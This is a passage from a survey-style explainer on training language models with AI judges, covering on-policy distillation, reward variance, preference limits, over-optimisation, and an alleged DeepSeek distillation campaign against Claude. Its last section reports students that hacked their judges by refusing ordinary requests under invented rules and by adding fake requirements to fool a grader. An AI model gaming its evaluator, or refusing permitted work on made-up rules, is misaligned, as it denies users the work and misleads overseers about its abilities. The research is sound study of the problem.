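A test for new abilities would have to count problems that the student couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts before training but could solve afterwards. None of these results includes such a count.

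### A score for every token

As *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, on-policy distillation gives each token its own credit, while GRPO spreads one score evenly over the whole answer. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. In the simplest version, the training program then uses

advantage of a token = log p_T(token) − log p(token)

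where p_T is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does become more probable, and the others become less probable. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats these values as a reward, which makes the teacher a kind of judge.

To see why this helps, suppose an answer involves 20 choices between two options, and the student makes each at random. One choice determines whether the answer is right, and the other 19 are harmless, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore".

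When four of the eight answers in a group are right, GRPO gives every token in the right answers an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong ones −1. At the choice that matters, these add up to a push of 8 towards the right option. Each harmless choice also gets a push of about √8, or 2.8, in a random direction, because by chance each of its options usually appears in more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. Together, the 19 accidental pushes have a size of about 12, which is larger than the useful push. Over 100 such groups, the useful pushes add up to 800, while the accidental ones at each harmless choice mostly cancel out and leave about 28. The student therefore learns the right option eventually, but it needs many samples.

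A good teacher's probabilities can locate the mistake in a single answer. If the student gives two options a probability of 50% each and picks the wrong one, while the teacher gives the right one 99%, the advantage at that token is log(0.01 / 0.5), or −3.9. For harmless choices where the teacher also gives each option 50%, the advantage is log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, says that token scores carry more information as the answer gets longer. It compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade every move.

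Alibaba's developers measured the difference when they trained Qwen3. They started with a student that had already imitated a teacher's answers, then continued in one of two ways. Thinking Machines reproduces their results:

| Training | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
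| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

These test scores are based on answer keys, so they reflect more than style. But they don't show how much the student could have learned from the token scores without the earlier imitation. When Thinking Machines repeated the experiment, its student had first imitated 400,000 answers by a strong reasoning model.

In a more controlled comparison without imitation, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's accuracy in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Each step also needed less computation, so the copy took 50 to 100 times less computation in total. Most of the effort in reinforcement learning had gone into searching for a good strategy, and the copy could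 skip that search because its teacher had already done it.

In another run, the copy trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single calculus problem and came close to the teacher's accuracy on AIME 2024. Since one problem can't contain the mathematics needed for a whole competition, the base model must already have had most of it, and the teacher's scores mainly changed how the model used it.

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, which Qwen3-8B had never seen. Training the model on a mix of those documents and ordinary chat raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%. The knowledge score also rose to 41%, although the teacher knew nothing about the documents.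 The student had learned the new facts from the documents, and distillation apparently helped it use them.

### How close this is to judging

On-policy distillation minimises KL(p ‖ p_T), which is the RLHF objective with no reward and with the teacher as the reference model. If a training program already has a KL penalty, switching it to distillation can take one line of code. But without a reward, the optimal solution is the reference model itself, so the best possible student is an exact copy of the teacher. Training on a judge's preferences doesn't have this limit, because a judge can prefer answers that are better than any it would write.

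In the simplest version of on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes other versions, in which the student receives the teacher's probabilities for many or all of the possible next tokens. The student then learns what the teacher would have written instead, information that a preference does not contain.

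Token scores also measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, and learning to resemble a stronger model doesn't always help the student more. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of about four billion parameters and broadly similar ability. One was Alibaba's post-trained model, and the other was a base model that the researchers had trained with GRPO. The student learned more from the GRPO-trained teacher, although that teacher scored lower on benchmarks. At the start, the GRPO-trained teacher's most likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. The overlap with Alibaba's model eventually reached a similar level, but the student trained with that model remained less accurate.

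In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. They gave one copy its earlier version as a teacher and another copy a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student. Both copies fell back to about the student's level before reinforcement learning. The larger teacher's token scores pulled the student towards the family's old way of reasoning, even though the student's new way worked better for a model of its size.

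Teachers were more useful when they had learned something the student hadn't. A seven-billion-parameter teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student much more than the same teacher did without that extra training. When training failed because the student and teacher reasoned too differently, the researchers could often make it work by having the student imitate some of the teacher's answers first.

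Even the teachers that failed to improve their students tended to give higher total scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the scores contained useful information, but that the student couldn't use it through small changes to its token probabilities. If so, a model that fails as a token-by-token teacher might still judge whole answers well.

A judge of whole answers also has the advantage of seeing how they end. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studies agents that take many actions, and points out that the teacher scores each token without knowing the outcome. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student worked out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic, overlooking that they would melt. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but didn't penalise the wrong final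 answer, because it followed from what came before. An ordinary judge would have marked the answer wrong without locating the mistake. Li and colleagues also found that token scores became less reliable later in long answers, where the student had moved further from anything the teacher would write.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model by running it. A developer who can only exchange messages with a stronger model has to ask it for answers, criticism or scores instead.

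### The allegation that DeepSeek used Claude as a judge

At least one developer may have used a competitor's model to score answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and others to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which another model could be trained to imitate.

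Anthropic bases the attribution on account metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and uses the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The announcement includes no reply from DeepSeek.

In June, after Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is a common technique across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Neither point settles whether DeepSeek used Claude for grading.

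If the allegation is true, it shows that developers consider a stronger model's judgements worth obtaining, but not what DeepSeek gained from them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of grading requests or name a model that DeepSeek trained with the grades. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges had graded one answer, they would cover fewer than 4,700 prompts at 32 answers each, the number Z.ai used for GLM-5. That is very little for training a large model directly. But DeepSeek could have used the grades to train its own judge, and Ye and Benton's proxy judges needed only several thousand assessments to recover most of the gain.

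According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the U.S. government's later accusations nor Anthropic's figures measure how widespread the practice is in China. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillation campaigns collect by around 90 to 99%.

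## How much the strength of the judge matters

How fast a model learns from a judge depends partly on the judge's accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order, and partly on how far apart its scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate judge can therefore teach more slowly than an inaccurate one. Developers who pay a frontier model to grade answers expect a better judge to produce a better student, but they usually measure the judge by its accuracy, which doesn't capture the gaps between its scores.

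### Two judges and four answers

Suppose a student is equally likely to write any of four answers, A, B, C and D, whose true quality is 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of ten. Judge 1 ranks them perfectly but gives them all almost the same score. Judge 2 spreads its scores widely but ranks C above B.

In a simple policy gradient step, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(p × (r − m)), where p is that probability, r is the answer's score and m is the average score. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

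| Answer | True quality | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score | Probability after a step with Judge 1 | With Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7.3 | 9 | 25.9% | 54.7% |
| B | 6 | 7.2 | 4 | 25.3% | 15.7% |
| C | 4 | 7.1 | 5 | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| D | 2 | 7.0 | 2 | 24.1% | 9.5% |

With Judge 1, the exponent for answer A is 0.25 × (7.3 − 7.15), or about 0.04. With Judge 2, it is 0.25 × (9 − 5), or 1. The student's average true quality rises from 5 to 5.06 with Judge 1 and to 6.31 with Judge 2, despite Judge 2's mistake.

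Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between an answer's score and the average score, with each answer weighted by how often the student writes it. Judge 1's variance is 0.0125 and Judge 2's is 6.5.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would spread out Judge 1's scores, but it would also amplify random differences and couldn't separate answers with equal scores. A judge can use its whole scale and still fail to separate one student's answers, like a strict examiner who gives every beginner a 1.

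### Why learning slows down

The exponent above also explains the proof. An answer gets only a small push if its score is close to the average. An answer the student rarely writes also gets a small push, even if its score is extreme. So when all the likely answers have similar scores, every push is small.

Razin and colleagues showed that low variance also keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the updates stay small for longer. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If one judge's variance is a thousandth of another's, this minimum time is ten times as long.

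Two further proofs cover tabular policies, which adjust each answer's probability separately. For any starting student, there is a perfectly accurate judge from which it learns arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it learns fast. The inaccurate judge scores one very good answer far above all others and ranks the rest wrongly.

They also proved that the best judge depends on the student. Suppose a problem has two good solutions, one algebraic and one geometric, and one judge rewards only the algebraic solution while another rewards only the geometric one. A student that sometimes tries algebra but almost never geometry will learn quickly from the first judge and hardly at all from the second, and the reverse is true for a student with the opposite habits. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

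### Accuracy and variance in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter student with several judges. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. Five of the judges were reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences over different mixtures of the student's own answers and other models' answers. They made another judge by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

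| Judge | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the student's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed judge improved the student much more slowly than less accurate judges did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect judges improved its student more than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM's scores were the measure of success. In longer training, the imperfect judges' students stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, so accuracy matters more the longer a student trains.

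After one pass, the student's gain had a correlation of 0.83 with the judge's reward variance and −0.51 with the judge's accuracy on other models' answers. A measure combining variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are only rough guides because there were so few judges, and one had its rewards deliberately compressed.

The researchers also tested four public reward models, with two to eight billion parameters, as judges for students with up to three billion. The best judge differed from student to student. One judge's scores had the highest variance for every student, and students' scores rose the most under that judge. But it was inaccurate, and the students' true quality did not rise accordingly.

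For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice, because selection depends only on the ranking. Benchmarks that measure ranking accuracy are therefore more useful for choosing a judge for best-of-n than for training.

### Mistakes that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues extended this work in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) to 13 reward models and four students with one to three billion parameters. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that in theory should do no harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the student's gain better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

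Some of the judge's mistakes can even speed up learning. Suppose a student gives an excellent answer, worth 1 point, 1% of the time; a mediocre one, worth 0.8 points, 20% of the time; and answers worth −1 the rest of the time. The average score is −0.62, so the exponent is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer soon displaces the excellent one, and learning stalls. If the judge wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer would gain probability.

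Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting a second requirement. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the student only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked when all-or-nothing rewards failed. Partial credit therefore doesn't always help, although it always did in the example of the hidden string of ones and zeros. A judge that rewards every small improvement can leave a weak student producing answers that are only fairly good.

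### When a stronger verifier helps

Song and colleagues found that filtering helps most when a strong verifier checks a weak generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also considered how difficult each problem was. They had 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, write and check answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers had no answer key.

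Verifiers were better at accepting correct answers when the problems were easier. Their ability to catch wrong answers depended more on which model had written the answers than on how hard the problems were. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, strong generators made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, while weak ones tended to contradict themselves.

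On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On hard maths problems, which the average model solved 10 to 30% of the time, the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65% (chance is 50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution.

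They then compared GPT-4o with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as filters. GPT-4o's advantage was largest with weak and medium generators on problems of medium difficulty. It had little advantage on very easy or very hard problems, or with a strong generator, because neither verifier helped much in those cases.

This is good news for a weak student, whose mistakes are the easiest to catch. But the stronger verifier added little on some problems, including the hardest, where a student would most need new abilities. That may be a limit of models of GPT-4o's generation. "Hard" meant hard for most of the models in the study, and a judge that can solve those problems should do better. The experiment tested only filtering, so it doesn't show how much a student would learn from either verifier.

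### Changing only the judge

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested judges of different strengths in training. They trained three judges on half of a set of answer pairs that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, then had each judge label the other half. GPT-4 also labelled that second half, from written instructions alone. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on each set of labels and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

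| Source of the labels | Student's score |
|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 4.84 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, with instructions only | 4.52 |
| People | 4.63 |

GPT-4 came last, but the smaller judges had an advantage because they had trained on human labels for the same task. The test also wasn't very sensitive to label quality. When Tao and Li used only pairs where the smallest judge disagreed with people, the student's score still rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 with all the pairs. Human labels are noisy, and the separate reward model agreed with the small judge in 44% of these disagreements. The student also imitated the judge's chosen answers before the DPO stage, so some of its gain probably came from copying reasonable answers and didn't depend on which ones the judge chose.

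In reinforcement learning, a small judge can be enough when it has a good rubric, because the rubric lists what to look for. *EvoLM* (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter students with judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The student trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge had the highest average score, 69.3%. Larger judges produced students that scored 66.5 to 69.0%. Even the smallest judge, which was poor at applying rubrics, produced a student that scored 67.9%. *QUBRIC* (2026) likewise found little difference between a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary frontier model.

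The way developers extract a verdict can matter more than the judge's size. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers was 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote its verdicts out. A student trained with this judge raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while one trained with an eight-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts reached 0.594. However, the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels, so the small judge was partly a copy of a stronger one, like the proxy judges that Ye and Benton trained on Claude Opus's assessments.

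A judge can also be too weak. In *RANGER* (2026), a search agent did much worse with an 8-billion-parameter judge than with a 24-billion-parameter one, but moving up to a 128-billion-parameter judge improved the agent only marginally. The smallest judge gave the most generous scores and the largest the strictest.

Larger reward models have helped more with some tasks than others. Swamy and colleagues found little benefit from them for summaries. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model produced better results on reasoning tests than a nine-billion-parameter one, but the smaller one produced better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat ability. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter student with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results in chat, even after a correction for style, and about 3%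 higher accuracy than the smallest on the 2025 AIME competition. Results on code differed by less than 1%. With the smallest reward model, the student tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

A judge that ranks answers better doesn't always produce a measurably better student. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a better and a worse judge in maths training. The student with the better judge scored 1.3 points higher, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). After training, that student solved 31 test problems that it had failed in four attempts before, and failed 15 that it had solved before. A student trained with random rewards gained 25 problems and lost 22 by the same count, so many of the new solutions were probably luck.

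### A strong judge's knowledge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked whether a student gains anything from what its judge knows. They trained students with seven and eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point. The judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is far stronger than the students, and Qwen3.5-9B. Another reward used no judge and was based on the answer the untrained student gave most often when asked the same question many times.

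The table gives the students' true scores on new questions out of 100, averaged over two students and three sets of questions.

| Source of reward | Score on new questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default settings | 66.7 |
| Student's own most common answers | 69.9 |
| Answer key | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 |

Qwen accepted 70 to 80% of the students' answers, including many wrong ones, so training gave its students no incentive to say "I don't know". Results were better with Claude as the judge, but only two points better than with no judge. Yue and Vance tracked individual questions and found that Claude's knowledge added 0.8 correct answers per hundred. An untrained student could do about as well as Claude's student by answering each question 32 times and saying "I don't know" when its answers disagreed too much.

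The student had mainly learned when to rely on its own answers. A strong judge might help more with reasoning, because methods carry over to new problems more easily than facts do.

### Preferences as a direction

If weak and strong judges produce similar students, much of what the students learn may come from the pairs of answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a student that solved 76.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Two weaker Llama models, which solved 75.7% and 44.4%, answered a set of prompts. Training the student with DPO to prefer the better model's answers raised its score to 81.5%, while training it to imitate those answers lowered its score to 70.3%.

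The student therefore ended up better than both models whose answers it had learned from. Another experiment suggests how. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold headings and counted the headings in its new answers:

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer answers with 3 to answers with 2 | 81.1 |
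| Prefer answers with 2 to answers with 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer some answers with 3 to others with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings brought its number of headings down towards three. Training it to prefer three headings over two increased the number until nearly every word was a heading. Preferences provide a direction but no stopping point, so a student can improve beyond the preferred answer, but it can also go much too far.

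The researchers proved a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The closer a model's arrow points to the correct one, the more accurate the model. The better of two weak models points closer to the correct direction, so subtracting the worse model's arrow from the better one's leaves an arrow that points partly the right way. The rest of that arrow consists of the weak models' errors, but with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and weak models with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. If training goes on too long, the weak models' errors build up in the student.

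The paired answers also have to differ enough in quality. The researchers paired answers from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and had GPT-4o score their quality from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the average difference in score grew, up to about 0.55 points, after which larger differences added little. But training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The researchers suspect that DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers, which were far better than the student's own.

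When one answer is clearly better, even a simple rule can identify it. The rule of always choosing the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, which helps explain why it worked about as well as GPT-4o's labels. A strong judge should help more when answers are close in quality, as answers from the same student often are. Tao and Li found that their smallest judge was reliable when one answer was clearly better, and that most of its disagreements with people were about close pairs.

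Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse case, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. When strong models learned to predict human preferences between chatbot answers, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The researchers attribute the gains to knowledge the strong model already has, which the supervisor only has to draw out; a weak student has less of this knowledge.

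### What rankings leave out

Even a perfect judge can mislead a student if it gives only rankings. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) compares training on preferences to an election in which each query votes for the strategy that answers it best.

Suppose a student can use a direct, a careful or a specialised strategy. It can't tell in advance which kind of query it faces, so it has to use the same strategy for all three queries below. The numbers give the value of each answer.

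| | Direct | Careful | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total value | 2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Points from rankings | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last row uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. The direct strategy wins with four points, although the careful strategy, which never comes first but also never fails, is worth more in total.

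More comparisons wouldn't help, because no training method can use rankings alone to distinguish this case from one where the careful answers are worth 0.1 each instead of 0.9. Every ranking would stay the same, but the careful strategy would be worth only 0.3 in total, and the direct one would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any pre-trained model and any method of learning from preferences, there is some goal on which the best available student outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of new answers. The proof assumes that there are far more possible queries than strategies, and that training only chooses among strategies the model already has. It also concerns the worst possible goal, so the gap may be much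 smaller on ordinary tasks.

Random disagreement between judges can sometimes show how much better one option is than another, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. But this works only if developers know how the disagreement depends on the difference in value, and Zhao and colleagues proved that some other patterns of disagreement don't solve the problem. If an AI judge gives the same verdict every time, its verdicts don't show how large the difference is.

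The careful strategy in this example resembles backtracking, in which a model checks or corrects its earlier steps. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the backtracking by DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model served no purpose on the problems they examined, though the habit protects against occasional mistakes. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, with backtracking in only one answer in each pair. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A student trained on such preferences could lose a habit it needs for harder problems. Developers can tell the judge not to penalise backtracking, but only if they already know it is useful.

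Scores can fix the problem more generally. In the example, knowing that the careful answers are worth 0.9 is enough to identify the best strategy. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that combines rankings with a few scores and keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of scores it needs grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

The training algorithm also has to preserve the sizes of the differences between scores, which GRPO may lose when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose half the answers in each group use the direct strategy and half use the careful one. With the division, the direct answers get an advantage of +1 on each of the first two queries and −1 on the third, so training favours the direct strategy, as the rankings did. Without the division, their advantages are +0.05, +0.05 and −0.45, so training favours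 the careful strategy.

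## Exploiting the judge and absorbing its hidden traits

Training on judgements raises the judge's score, which is only an estimate of answer quality. If a judge overrates some kind of answer, such as a long or confident one, the student can raise its score more by writing that kind of answer than by improving. Early in training, score and quality usually rise together. Later, once the student has made the easy improvements, more of each gain in score comes from the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the judge's score lowers true quality.

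### A rise and then a fall

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a second, trusted judge, and human judges are too expensive to ask at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a student's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

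The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised student and the original one. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both can depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold scores are:

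| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the proxy's top-scoring answer from 60,000 gives a worse result here than choosing it from ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

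Random errors alone don't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average, because half of its lead is noise. It is still expected to be better than an answer that scores three points above average. True quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example if the judge makes larger mistakes on unusual answers and the student starts to write more of them.

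Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

DPO students also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods. Smaller students exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

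In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty did little to stop the student from exploiting the judge. The gold score depended only on how far the student had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Students that fooled the gold judge

Liu and colleagues updated this design in March 2026 with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They had it score about 164,000 answers, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some of these smaller judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, then went through a round of reinforcement learning, which mainly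 stopped them from producing malformed output.

The smaller judges then trained three students: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. During training, the gold judge also scored the students' answers to 1,000 prompts they had not trained on.

Most students trained by judges that didn't reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose for a while and then fell sharply. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

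With the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judging by the scores alone, the small judges seemed to have succeeded in training small students to write answers that a much stronger model rated highly.

The researchers read the Llama student's answers and found that it had learned to mislead the judges. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that justified the refusal, and added text presenting the refusal as correct. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the student wrote no essay, and the gold judge gave its response a 9.

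The same student did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The table also includes a second Llama student, which the researchers trained with an eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama student, judge comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
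| Llama student, judge giving scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An eight-billion-parameter model thus scored higher in creative writing than several leading models of 2025. The second student did almost as well as o3 on both parts of the test. It had learned to add new requirements to the request, ones its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked down the other model's answer for missing them. The two Qwen students trained with the scoring judge did not reach the same level, so not every student finds such an effective trick.

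A high score from a strong judge is therefore poor evidence that a student has gained an ability. Using a different judge for the final test is a common precaution, but it didn't help here, even though GPT-4.1 also compared answers in a different format and on different prompts. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model lacks. Reading a sample of the answers exposed the problem, and a test with an answer key would have too, because a refusal doesn't solve a maths problem. Story writing has no answer key, so the gains Ye and Benton measured with Claude Opus's scores are open to the same doubt.

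### Defences that Liu and colleagues tried

The judges' instructions already prohibited manipulative answers, because early trials had produced some. After finding the new trick, the researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it. A KL penalty did not protect the judges that gave scores without reasoning.

Several other changes made the smaller judges agree more closely with the gold judge. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

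| Smaller judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did students' gold scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without examples from the gold judge | 85.1 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples from the gold judge | 86.0 | No |
| 8 billion, very short reasoning copied from the gold judge | 79.9 | No |
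| 4 billion, long reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes, at least partly through deception |
| 8 billion, long reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge didn't predict what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet students exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges had nearly equal agreement but opposite results. Agreement was measured on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote, whereas a student in training keeps writing new kinds of answers until it finds one that the judge overrates.

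The difference between those two four-billion-parameter judges also suggests how the students learned to fool a gold judge that never trained them. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so a trick that works on the copy also works on the original. The other judges had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect the tricks that exploited them. If this explanation is right, a close copy of a strong judge is harder to exploit in ways the strong judge would detect, but it is less useful for revealing the strong judge's own mistakes.

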